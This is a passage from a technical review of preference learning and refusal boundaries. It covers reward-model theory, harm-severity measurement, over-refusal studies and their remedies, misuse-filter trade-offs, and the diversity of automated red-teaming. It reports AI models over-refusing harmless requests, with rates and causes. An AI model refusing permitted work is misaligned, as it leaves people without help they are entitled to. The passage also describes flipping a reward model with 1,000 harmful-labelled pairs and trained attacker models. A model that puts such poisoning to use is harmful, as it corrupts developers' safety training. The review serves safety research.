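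In the 2022 data, the collection plan sharpened the shift further, because harmlessness comparisons fell from nearly half of the first batch to none of the last. Bai and colleagues also worried that training makes a model's responses less varied, and partly countered this by showing workers several versions of the model at once. This adds variety among the better responses and, if some versions are older, perhaps a few more mistakes.

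### Order is cheap and severity is expensive

Even when the data do contain bad responses, comparisons give a poor idea of how bad they are. Let R be the true gap in reward between two responses and P the probability that a rater prefers the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, P changes with R at a rate of P(1 − P), so a small error in P turns into an error in R that is larger by a factor of

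1 / (P(1 − P)) = e^R + 2 + e^(−R).

For large gaps, this is practically e^R.

| Reward gap | Raters who prefer the better response | Error multiplier | Comparisons needed to estimate the gap to within 0.5 (one standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 88,000 |

The last column assumes that raters choose exactly as the formula predicts, but real raters sometimes click on the wrong response. If they do so 1% of the time, a gap of 5 looks like a gap of 4.1, and a gap of 10 looks like 4.6. Collecting more comparisons won't make the two much easier to tell apart, because at that error rate no gap can look larger than about 4.6.

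Suppose, again with invented figures, that type D, which omits a warning, is worth 5 points less than the good answer A, and E is worth 10 points less. If raters compare A with D 100 times, A has about a 50% chance of winning every comparison. Against E, that chance is 99.5%. A developer who sees A win every comparison against both learns that both are worse than A, but very little about which one could seriously injure someone. A handful of direct comparisons between D and E would show which is worse, but preference data seldom contain that pair.

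Raters can also report how strongly they prefer one response to another, as workers could in the 2022 study. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. In a footnote, they suggest that penalising bad behaviour more strongly might improve the model's worst outputs.

### Climbing in small steps

The exponential factor also hurts the search for good responses. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that collect comparisons while they train. For all earlier methods, the known guarantees on the number of comparisons grow exponentially with the largest possible reward gap, R_max. These guarantees are useless for questions with one right answer, because the right answer beats the others almost every time.

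Chen and colleagues trace the trouble to the choice of opponent. Several methods compare a response from the current model with one from the original model. Once the current model is much better, it wins nearly always, even when its own response is mediocre, and the result says little about how to improve. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, raises the standard of the opponent as training goes on:

1. It takes the original model as the opponent.
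2. In each round, the current model and the opponent both answer a prompt, and a rater picks the better answer.
3. It updates the current model to fit all the comparisons so far, with a bonus for responses that could plausibly beat the opponent often.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the trained model becomes the new opponent, and the process starts again from step 2. The number of such stages is R_max, rounded up.

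The bonus in step 3 is the main change from earlier methods, which rewarded responses that might have a high score. Large gaps make scores hard to estimate, but not the probability of beating a given opponent. Within a stage, the learner's win rate against the opponent steadily approaches the best achievable rate. If the best response would win 99.99% of the time and the learner gets within 20 percentage points of that, the learner wins about 80% of the time, which puts it roughly 1.4 points ahead of the opponent. This gain is small compared with a gap of 10, but each stage adds another. Once the opponent is good enough that the learner is within a point of it, win rates translate into rewards without the exponential factor.

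The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best policy is then, apart from logarithmic terms, of order

d · R_max⁷ / ε²,

where d is the number of features that describe a comparison. A seventh power is much better than an exponential in the long run, but the long run starts late. If the constants are ignored, R⁷ drops below e^R only for gaps above about 21. At a gap of 10, it is ten million against 22,000. The theorem settles whether the exponential is unavoidable, which earlier researchers had suspected, more than it predicts savings at realistic sizes.

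The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, three rounds of data collection, and a reward model in place of human raters. Chen and colleagues simplified the bonus because the full version was too slow to run. On AlpacaEval 2, a public test of how well models follow instructions, SE-POPO scored 40.1, compared with 38.2 for the best earlier exploration method and 36.1 for a method without deliberate exploration. On new prompts like those used in training, the three methods scored within a percentage point of each other. The bonus tends to encourage longer responses, and SE-POPO's were slightly longer than those from the method without deliberate exploration.

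A separate test of the choice of opponent is more informative. After two rounds, the model's win rate against the original was 87.0% when both responses came from the latest model and 86.8% when one came from the original. Average rewards differed much more, at −3.35 and −4.09 respectively. The model that kept facing the original barely changed in the third round, because it had already learned to beat that weak opponent and training gave it little pressure to improve further.

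SE-POPO avoids needing exponentially many comparisons by moving away from poor responses, so it doesn't help a developer measure how bad they are. The same idea could be adapted to do that. If a developer finds nine responses that divide the 10-point gap between A and E into one-point steps, they can estimate each step and add up the results. This gives the whole gap to within 0.5 with about 2,000 comparisons, instead of the 88,000 needed to compare A with E directly. However, it requires responses of every quality from good to terrible, and a model that has been through several rounds of training has mostly stopped producing those in the lower half of that range.

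### Pairing the best of N with the rest

Many developers build preference data by sampling N responses to a prompt and having a judge pick the best. They pair it with a rejected response, either a random one from the remaining N − 1 or the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs.

They assume that the judge never makes a mistake. In the usual account of the Bradley–Terry formula, probabilities between 0 and 1 come from disagreement among raters. Here they come from sampling, because a middling response is sometimes the best of its batch and sometimes the rejected one. The cleanest case is a slight idealisation in which the rejected response is drawn separately from the model. Let p(y) be the model's probability of producing response y, F(y) its probability of producing something no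 better than y, and F⁻(y) its probability of producing something strictly worse. All N samples are no better than y with probability F(y)^N, so y is the best of N with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N. With unlimited data, the learned reward is the logarithm of how much more often y appears as the winner than as the loser,

r(y) = log[(F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N) / p(y)] + a constant.

This reward always ranks responses correctly. If the rejected response is the worst of a separate batch, a similar formula holds and also ranks responses correctly. There is no exact formula for the pairs developers use in practice, where the winner and loser come from the same batch. Because the better response always wins, a reward model can always improve its fit by widening the gap between their rewards, and only the model's own limits restrict that gap. As N grows, however, the learned rewards approach those of the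 idealised cases.

The size of the learned gaps depends on how common the responses are. With N = 4 and the shares from the painkiller example (70%, 20%, 6%, 3% and 1%), the learned rewards for A to E are 0.3, −3.2, −6.4, −9.4 and −13.8. If retraining cuts E from 1% of answers to 0.1% and D takes up the difference, E's learned reward falls to −20.7 and the others hardly change. E scores about 7 points lower because it has become rarer, even though the dose is as dangerous as before.

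Choosing N involves a trade-off between margin and connectivity. The margin is the learned gap between two responses. It grows in proportion to N, which makes small training errors less likely to reverse the order. Connectivity measures how well the training pairs determine the comparisons that matter in use. It is the smallest possible ratio, over any two candidate reward functions, of their average squared disagreement on the training pairs to their average squared disagreement on the test pairs. Connectivity is close to zero if two reward functions can agree on almost every training pair and still disagree on the test pairs.

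Raising N can shrink connectivity exponentially, because the comparisons concentrate on a few pairs. Nearly every comparison involves one of the very best responses when the opponent is random, and is between the top and the bottom when the opponent is the worst of N. In the painkiller example, about six of 10,000 pairs compare D with E when N = 2. When N = 4 and the opponent is the worst response, the expected number is about 0.02. E appears more often in the larger batch, losing in about 4% of pairs compared with 2%, but its opponent is almost always A, and that comparison gives the least information about severity.

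Pukdee and colleagues conclude that developers should use a large N when preference labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. In a synthetic test, the larger N was better with few pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to ten percentage points. With real prompts and responses from a Llama model, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2, but a smaller N was never better.

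The advice for scarce labels depends on how much work each label takes. Pukdee and colleagues say that a knockout tournament can find the best of N responses with at most log₂ N comparisons, but log₂ N is the number of rounds. A knockout among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons. If raters judge two responses at a time, the 2,048 pairs require about 30,700 comparisons, while the alternative requires 8,192. A large N saves labeling work only when a judge can pick the best of a batch almost at a glance, which may be possible with images but is hardly possible with 16 answers to a medical question.

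### Filling the space between harmful and acceptable

Pukdee and colleagues' other recommendation bears more directly on safety. The margin between two responses grows faster with N if the model often produces responses whose quality lies between them. Pukdee and colleagues call the probability of such responses the "between mass". In the painkiller example, only type D lies between the acceptable type C and the dangerous type E. If D's share rises from 3% to 6% and A's share falls by the same amount, the learned gap between C and E widens from 7.4 to 8.4 points.

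A developer can use this to strengthen the distinctions that matter most. For safety, the recommended approach is to sample from a model that produces many mediocre responses, flawed but not obviously dangerous. For reasoning, the useful responses are those that are nearly correct. For general use, the recommendation is a broad spread of responses from middling to high quality.

Researchers tested the idea by making responses in some quality bands more or less common before drawing pairs, with N = 4 and a random opponent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of prompts and responses that people have annotated for harmlessness, adding responses from around the 15th percentile of quality gave the clearest improvement in the reward model's accuracy. Making those responses less common reduced accuracy, and adding responses from around the 85th percentile reduced it substantially. Adding high-scoring responses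 also reduced accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems.

This is a concern for anyone who relies on repeated collection to improve safety, because each round makes high-scoring responses more common, and that shift hurt results on PKU-SafeRLHF. The same shift worked well for Bai and colleagues, who were aiming only for helpfulness when they collected from successive models. In the newer experiment, Pukdee and colleagues measured whether a reward model ranked pairs correctly, but they leave open how the choice of data affects a language model trained on the resulting scores. Higher accuracy on pairs also doesn't show that the sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful.

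### How accurate are reward models on harmful responses?

The theory predicts that reward models will easily separate harmful responses from good ones but will measure the severity of harm poorly. Recent measurements are mostly consistent with this, though few test severity directly.

Reward models are good at the easy part of the task, which is telling a good response from a bad one. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the best agreement with annotated preferences is 94% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and 84% on its harder successor. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) gave a leading reward model 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice, matched for length and hedging, on subjects from medicine to home repairs. The model scored the sound advice higher in every pair.

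The average gap was 37 points. Taken literally, this means that raters would choose the harmful advice about once in ten million billion comparisons, a rate too low for any set of human judgements to establish. The average gap ranged from 31 points for home safety to 44 for relationships, though bad advice about relationships is probably not the more dangerous of the two. Puri and Prakash then trained the same model briefly on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the politer one was marked as better. This reduced the average gap, and so the apparent severity of the harmful advice, to 3 points, but the model still ranked the sound advice higher in about 90% of pairs.

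Even the order was easy to reverse. Training the model on 1,000 pairs with the harmful advice labelled as better, all from medicine or all from finance, made it prefer harmful advice in 88% or 98% of the test pairs across all eight subjects. Its score on the safety part of the harder RewardBench fell only from 96% to 85% or 90%. A developer who relied on that score would think the reward model was decent, with a slight weakness.

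The design of the test may be part of the reason. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced it, explains that for most subjects a reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones. The order of the three doesn't affect the result, so if they were a useless answer, a misleading one and a lethal one, a reward model could rank the lethal answer second and still get full marks.

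Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing severity in *Probing Preference Representations*. They trained a simple classifier on each reward model's internal state to see whether it contained information about harm. For the best model, the classifier separated harmful from harmless responses with 90.9% accuracy, which fell to 87.3% when slightly harmful responses formed a third group. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 70.1% for another model and from 54.5% to 48.0% for a third. Some decline is expected because three groups are harder to guess than two, so the results are better evidence of how much reward models differ than of a general failure to grade harm. The source data had four levels of harm, but they merged the top two, so the results cannot show whether a reward model distinguishes serious harm from the worst kind. Information in a model's internal state also does not necessarily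 affect the score it gives.

Reward models can learn how severe a violation is if the training labels include severity. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) tested several models on ranking responses by how badly they broke a set of rules. The paper's own model did best by a wide margin, and most of the gain came from training examples labelled by severity. The test pairs were produced by the same procedure as the training examples, so the result doesn't show how well the model would rank severity in other data.

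Graded preferences help too. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compares a plain Bradley–Terry model with one trained on how strongly raters preferred the winner. The plain model made 433 errors on RewardBench, scoring the wrong response higher by 3.8 points on average and by as many as 20. The model trained on preference strength made 282 errors, with an average gap of 0.5 points and a maximum of 2.5. The smaller gaps could partly come from a narrower range of scores overall, but the drop in the number of errors could not. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asks people to put a price on the difference between two responses. With five labellers and more than 25,000 pairs, training on these prices gave a mean squared error 56% lower than training on choices alone.

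Training on data collected where a reward model fails can also reduce its blind spots. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests how reliable reward models are when their inputs are altered, found nearly all of them fragile on safety questions. *ARES* (2026) describes a search for failures in both a language model and its reward model, followed by retraining on those failures. The reward model's accuracy on a set of requests that a model should decline rose from 78.7% to 94.8%, while its scores on chat and reasoning changed by less than half a percentage point. At least in that case, the reward model learned more about bad responses with almost no loss in its ability to judge good ones, though this required additional feedback.

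Developers have a reason to spend that feedback on the best responses instead. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models that reverse the order of the best responses with ones that reverse the order of the worst. Misranking the best responses ruined the trained model once optimisation became strong. The paper concludes that a reward model can guide training well if it ranks the best responses accurately. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that some ranking errors don't harm training and a few even help, so a reward model's overall accuracy is a weak guide to how good the trained model will be.

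Both findings concern how well the model does on average, from responses it chooses itself. The bottom of the ranking matters again when an attacker asks the same question many times and keeps the worst answer. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats this case separately from the ordinary one, in which a service draws several answers and keeps the best. The method converts each reward into a rank among the original model's responses, then reshapes the ranks differently for the two cases before training. Against the attacker, it depends on a reward model that can tell a bad response from a worse one.

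## Where does refusal begin, and how precisely is that line known?

A reward model scores responses, but a refusal depends mainly on the prompt. When a model declines a request, the model in effect classifies the request as one that should not be answered. Like any classifier, it can err in two ways, by answering a request it should have declined or by declining one it should have answered.

### Two errors and the cost of each

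Let H be the set of prompts that a developer wants the model to decline, and let B(x) be the probability that it declines prompt x. The two error rates are

missed refusals = the average of 1 − B(x) over prompts in H,

over-refusals = the average of B(x) over prompts outside H.

Rates of missed refusals and over-refusals are meaningful only together, because a model can eliminate the first by declining everything and the second by declining nothing. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9% to 85%, and its share of unsafe responses on three broader safety tests fell from 26% to 0.14%. But its refusal rate also rose from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

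The proportion of harmful requests matters too. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model declines 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it correctly declines 90 and wrongly declines 1,998, so 96% of its refusals are mistakes.

Where refusal should begin depends on how bad each error is. If a prompt has probability p of being harmful, a missed refusal costs M and an over-refusal costs R, then the model should decline when

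p > R / (R + M).

If answering a harmful prompt is as bad as refusing a harmless one, the model should decline when the prompt is more than 50% likely to be harmful. If answering a harmful prompt is 99 times as bad, the model should decline when that probability is above 1%. Two developers can therefore set different thresholds even if they agree on how likely every prompt is to be harmful.

### Random prompts and matched pairs

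A random sample of ordinary requests contains very few near the line. If one request in 1,000 is close enough for the right decision to be in doubt, a sample of 10,000 includes about ten of them. A model that gets half of those wrong differs from a perfect one on five requests in 10,000. Adding blatantly harmful requests doesn't help much, because they are just as far from the line on the other side. Level-set estimation avoids this problem by sampling where the classification is still uncertain, and matched pairs do something similar for refusals.

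A matched pair is two prompts that share a topic and differ only in what the user wants. One might ask for a neutral summary of a candidate's tax policy, and the other for a version meant to frighten pensioners into staying at home on election day. A model that reacts only to the topic treats both prompts alike, so it gets one of them wrong whether it answers both or declines both. The same model could get a perfect score on a test where all the harmful prompts were about explosives and all the harmless ones about cooking.

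López-Ávila and colleagues used pairs like this for training and testing. Their method is a kind of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. They add an instruction to refuse to each harmful prompt, use a separate classifier to check that the model refused, and train the model to give the same refusal without the instruction. With one attempt per prompt, this failed for 8,009 prompts, about 20%. These may be the hardest cases, and so the most informative about where refusal begins, so discarding them, though convenient, could lose useful data. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the failures to 79.

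To make the line more precise, the researchers also generated harmless counterparts to the harmful prompts. Training keeps the model close to its original behaviour on these counterparts. The researchers added about 5,000 of them to the training data and tested the effect on 1,539 new pairs, which they built from an earlier set of political prompts.

| | Trained without harmless counterparts | Trained with them |
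|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts declined | 91.88% | 87.72% |
| Harmless prompts declined | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Mistakes per 100 pairs | 41 | 16 |

The model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless prompts and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. If harmful and harmless prompts are equally common near the line, the change is worthwhile as long as a missed refusal is less than about seven times as bad as an over-refusal. If harmless prompts are ten times as common, that limit rises to about 70 times.

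The random-prompt problem would have hidden this trade-off. But the result comes from one topic and one model, and the classifier that checked the training refusals also graded the test. The pairs measure how closely the model follows the line the researchers drew when they labelled one prompt in each pair as harmful, not whether that line is in the right place.

### Do refusals survive rewording?

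A model with a stable refusal line should treat prompts with the same meaning the same way. An over-refusal rate does not show whether it does. Suppose a test contains 2,000 harmless requests, each in about five wordings, and a model declines 500 of the roughly 10,000 prompts, or 5%. It might be declining every wording of 100 requests, which would be mistaken but consistent. It might instead be declining just one wording of each of 500 requests, which would mean its behaviour depends on phrasing.

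In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) took 2,000 prompts from three existing collections of harmless but risky-sounding requests and generated five rewordings of each. To stay near the line, they kept only rewordings that automatic safety classifiers scored between 0.30 and 0.70 for risk, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rewordings also had to be close to the original in meaning and different enough in spelling.

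For each prompt a model refused, the researchers found the five most similar prompts it had answered. They calculated a "confusion" score from the differences between the refused prompt and those five in how the model represents the words, the probability it assigns to each next word, and how predictable the whole prompt is for it. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts that score at least 0.75.

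| Model | Harmless prompts declined | Confusion rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 47.9% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 2.5% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B declined almost the same number of prompts, yet their confusion rates differ by a factor of 100. Anonto and colleagues conclude that how often a model refuses and how consistently it does so are separate properties. That is very plausible, but the size of the contrast comes partly from the cutoff. The two models' average scores are 0.737 and 0.670, and most scores lie within a few hundredths of the average, so a cutoff of 0.75 turns a modest difference in scores into a very large difference in confusion rates. The score also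 relies on each model's internal signals, which can differ between models for reasons unrelated to refusal. A simpler measure would be the share of requests that a model answers in some wordings and refuses in others.

Mistral 7B declined 9.8% of the rewordings that looked riskiest and 4.2% of a group of low-risk ones close to the original. Among the declined prompts, the confusion rate was 28% in the risky group and 59% in the low-risk group. This suggests that the model is most inconsistent when it declines something that looks safe, although the two groups contain only about 18 and 32 refusals.

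All nine models are now old, so the table is a poor guide to current systems. But it is still a warning to anyone who maps refusals with a Gaussian process. If rephrasing a request can turn an answer into a refusal, testing one wording gives little information about another.

### Why correct labels aren't enough

Some over-refusal comes from flawed training data, as in the 2022 comparisons that rewarded exaggerated caution. But models still decline harmless requests after training on correctly labeled examples. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how training examples interact.

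Each training example pushes the model's parameters in a direction called its gradient. Refusals resemble one another, so harmful prompts paired with refusals push in much the same direction, and their effects add up. Helpful answers vary, so their pushes are more scattered. This becomes a problem when the combined push from the harmful examples also changes how the model responds to harmless prompts that resemble them.

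For a harmless prompt x, define the model's preference for refusing as

m = log P(refusal | x) − log P(helpful answer | x).

Let g_r be the gradient for teaching the model to refuse x, g_h the gradient for teaching it to answer x, and g the combined gradient from the harmful examples. After one small training step of size η on the harmful examples, the preference changes by approximately

η · (g_r · g − g_h · g).

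The dot products measure how far two training updates point in the same direction. If the update for refusing harmful prompts aligns more with the update for refusing x than with the one for answering x, it raises the preference for refusing x, even though every label is correct. If each step adds 0.003 to the log-odds of refusal and nothing offsets the increase, 1,000 steps multiply the odds by about 20.

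Chen and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the harmful examples pushed more towards refusal on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They also compared the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and these lookalikes. The two groups were visibly separate at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped more and more in later layers. This comparison is weaker evidence because it uses a flattened picture of a high-dimensional space, and groups that overlap in the picture may still be separate in the model.

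The remedy, GOAL, takes the gradient from each harmless lookalike and removes the part that lies along the ten main directions of the harmful gradients. A further training term pushes the representations of the two groups apart. The training set had only 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless lookalikes. The table gives the share of requests answered on OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult collection of harmless prompts that look harmful.

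| Model | Before training | Ordinary training on such data | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Llama 2 7B | 26% | 66% | 77% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20% | 59% | 73% |

For the two Llama models, most of the improvement came from ordinary training on a set that included examples near the line. Removing the shared directions helped further. That step alone raised the smaller Llama model from 66% to 72%, which supports the idea that the interaction between gradients causes some of the over-refusal. But ordinary training made Gemma slightly more reluctant on this test, though less so on XSTest.

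Chen and colleagues report that GOAL preserves safety. Across four safety tests, the smaller Llama model's failure rate rose from 0.2% to 1.4%, while Gemma's fell from 2.5% to 1.2% and the larger Llama model's stayed at 0.2%. Unlike López-Ávila and colleagues' work, these tests do not pair each harmless lookalike with a harmful request on the same topic, so how much GOAL worsens a model's decisions close to the line is still unknown.

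### Is there one line to find?

So far, we have assumed that the labels are correct. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether people's ratings of harm are stable enough to justify that assumption. They draw on a long tradition in survey research. In the 1960s, for instance, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question again later.

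The PluriHarms dataset contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of its prompts were judged equivalent in meaning, and in 281 cases the same person rated both prompts in a pair. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of these cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to one request about defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other request in the pair.

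That 100-point gap comes from one person rating one pair, and may be a mistake. The 17% is more worrying, but it comes from only three pairs, and the prompts in each pair differ in some details. Raters were better at ordering prompts. In four other pairs, where one prompt was clearly worse, they got the order wrong by more than 15 points in only 8% of cases. This fits what preference training shows about comparisons, which work well for ranking responses but can't be used to find where the acceptable ones end.

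People who rated similar prompts inconsistently also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, so a data-cleaning choice that few users will ever hear of can change which prompts count as harmful. The remaining raters weren't necessarily right. Someone who gives everything 100 is perfectly consistent, and people who rate near the top of the scale have less room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether dropping inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

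### What unstable labels do to a threshold

Unstable labels have different effects depending on whether the errors are balanced. Suppose each verdict has a probability e of being reversed at random. A type of response with a true acceptance rate of p then appears to have a rate of

p′ = e + (1 − 2e) · p.

If e is 0.1, painkiller answer D appears to have a rate of 0.46 instead of its true rate of 0.45. That is still on the correct side of the 0.5 threshold but closer to it, so the developer needs about 620 ratings, up from about 400, to place D two standard errors from the threshold. In this case, the developer can fix the problem by collecting more ratings.

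With a stricter threshold, more ratings don't help. If the developer requires 85% acceptance, answer A should pass because its true rate is 0.90, but the same random errors lower its apparent rate to 0.82, so it fails. Every type with a true rate below about 0.94 would also fail. The developer would have to estimate e, perhaps by asking some raters the same question twice, and correct for it.

Errors in one direction can change the result even when the threshold is 0.5. If raters miss the problem in one in ten of the responses they would otherwise reject, D's apparent rate becomes 0.505, so it passes. Collecting more ratings makes the developer more confident in this wrong result.

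How far a bias moves the line depends on how quickly opinion changes near it:

shift in the line ≈ bias in the acceptance rate / change in the acceptance rate per step.

In the example of frightening stories for ten-year-olds, 55% of parents accept level 7 and 40% accept level 8, so acceptance falls by 15 points per level. A bias of 10 points moves the limit by two-thirds of a level. If acceptance fell by only 2 points per level, the same bias would move the limit by five levels. A developer can therefore locate the limit more precisely when most people stop accepting stories at about the same level than when acceptance declines gradually over many levels.

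Level-set methods sample near the line, so they send most of the ratings to the cases that divide raters most evenly. If individual raters are also least sure of their own view on those cases, most of the ratings will be the least reliable ones. Repeating some questions in each batch would at least show when this is happening.

### Disagreement that more labels won't settle

Raters can also disagree for good reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several causes of disagreement that look the same in the data. A rater may have no real opinion and answer only because the form requires it. Two raters may define "harmful" differently, one thinking of the user and the other of the public. Or they may share a definition but hold different values. Clearer instructions would help with differing definitions, but not with differing values. Repeating questions wouldn't reveal either cause, because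 people can apply their own definition or values consistently.

Policy also varies with the setting. López-Ávila and colleagues contrast a civics tutor with a public-sector assistant, which might run on the same model but may need to refuse different election-related requests. They call the boundary between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information a "normative deployment choice, not objective ground truth". Off-the-shelf safety classifiers often can't express such a choice. Llama Guard 3, a widely used one, covers elections only as false information about how voting works, so a developer who measured safety by its verdicts wouldn't learn whether a model was refusing to write manipulative propaganda.

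Averaging the different lines would work poorly. If a hospital wants detailed answers about overdoses and the maker of a homework app for teenagers wants none, a compromise suits neither. The developer has to set the policy first, then collect labels from people applying it. This makes it much clearer where refusal begins, although unstable ratings still leave some uncertainty.

A prompt doesn't always reveal what the user intends, which also limits even a perfect policy. Suppose 2% of the people who send a particular question about a toxic chemical mean to hurt someone, and the rest are students, parents or safety officers who send exactly the same words. However much feedback is collected about the prompt, a rule based only on the prompt must either fail the 98% with legitimate reasons or help those who mean harm.

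### From refusing prompts to judging outputs

OpenAI's 2025 paper on safe-completions addresses a limit of earlier training, which taught models to comply in full or refuse outright depending on the user's apparent intent. This works well for openly malicious requests but badly for dual-use subjects such as biology and computer security, where a general answer is safe but detailed instructions may not be. Safe-completion training is instead based on what the model writes.

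In the reinforcement-learning stage, each response gets a score h for helpfulness and a score s for safety, and the reward is their product,

reward = h · s.

Suppose that both scores run from 0 to 1. A complete but dangerous answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it might earn 0.1. A response that explains the general principles, withholds the dangerous specifics and suggests a safe alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, earning the highest reward of the three. That response is safe to give to every user, so the model doesn't have to identify the dangerous 2%.

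OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. It also ran a controlled comparison between models that differed in their safety training. In both comparisons, safe-completion training made the models more helpful and safer, especially on dual-use prompts. OpenAI was testing its own method, and the results depend on its own policy and graders.

The remaining failures were also milder, probably because safe-completion training draws a line through the possible responses to each prompt. A refusal boundary divides the prompts themselves, so a model that puts a prompt on the wrong side may provide everything the user asked for. If the possible responses to a prompt formed a scale from 0 (a refusal) to 10 (full instructions) and the right limit were 4, a small error under safe-completion training would produce a response at level 5.

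The line between acceptable and excessive detail takes more work to map than a refusal boundary, which needs one verdict per prompt. On a scale of 11 levels of detail, finding the highest acceptable level takes about four reliable verdicts per prompt, even if the developer halves the range each time. Real responses also vary in more ways than their level of detail. Drawing the line by detail doesn't solve the problem with human ratings either, because someone still has to decide how much detail is too much.

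Refusal rates are less informative for a model trained this way, because it could stop refusing altogether and still withhold the part of every answer that the user needed. López-Ávila and colleagues measure refusals with one classifier and unsafe content with another for a related reason, which is that a response can avoid harm without being a refusal. To find over-refusal in such a model, a tester has to check whether the user received everything that was safe to give.

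### What now depends on the line

Developers also draw the line outside training. Many run filters, separate classifiers that block dangerous requests or responses, and these have the same two error rates. Concern about misuse can also delay a model's release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) for slowing down enough to build AI safely, and wrote that the company had taken voluntary steps of its own. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The extra time is meant for better testing and stronger security, so that bad actors can't easily misuse the models, according to AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to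 enhance safety & security* (2026). Constantin's *I take responsibility* (October 2026) reported Amodei's statement that Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model for four months.

A developer can make a misuse filter catch more harmful requests in two ways, and only one of them is a reason to delay a release. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 seek help with serious harm. A filter that catches 99% of those and blocks 0.1% of the rest lets 10 harmful requests through and blocks about 100,000 harmless ones. The developer could lower the filter's threshold at once. If it then caught 99.9% of the harmful requests but blocked 1% of the rest, it would let one harmful request through and block about a million harmless ones.

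For the gravest kinds of misuse, that might even be the right choice. If missing a harmful request is a million times as bad as blocking a harmless one, minimizing expected harm means blocking anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. That could block much of ordinary biology teaching. To reduce both errors together, the developer needs a filter that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Building one requires examples of both, with labels that raters would repeat if asked again.

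## How much of the harmful region does red-teaming cover?

Developers get many of their examples of harmful requests from red-teaming. A filter can learn from these examples only about the kinds of failure the red-teamers found, so it matters how much of the harmful region they searched. The region here consists of prompts, not responses.

In *Against The Achilles’ Heel*, a survey of more than 120 papers, Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025) note that automated red-teaming methods scale well but often find attacks that lack diversity. Much of this lack of diversity comes from rewarding the search only for attacks that succeed.

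### Why a successful search repeats itself

Suppose a red-teamer has 10,000 attempts and four kinds of attack, which succeed 60%, 30%, 5% and 1% of the time (invented figures). If the goal is to succeed as often as possible, this is the bandit problem with the sign reversed, because harmful responses are now the valuable ones. Under the Lai–Robbins formula, the three weaker kinds get about 50, 13 and 11 attempts, and the strongest gets the rest.

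The red-teamer ends up with roughly 6,000 examples of one failure. The weakest attack gets 11 attempts and has about a 90% chance of failing in all of them, so the developer probably won't learn that it works. With an equal share of the attempts, it would have succeeded about 25 times.

Trained attackers narrow their search in a similar way. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one model to attack another. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, a classifier judged which ones worked, and training made those more likely. The target model also learned to refuse attacks that had succeeded. In three runs, the attacker's first-attempt success rate on a separate set of requests rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%, while the average distance between attacks on the same request fell by 37% to 39%. One broad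 family of attacks grew from 14% of the successes early in training to 63% near the end.

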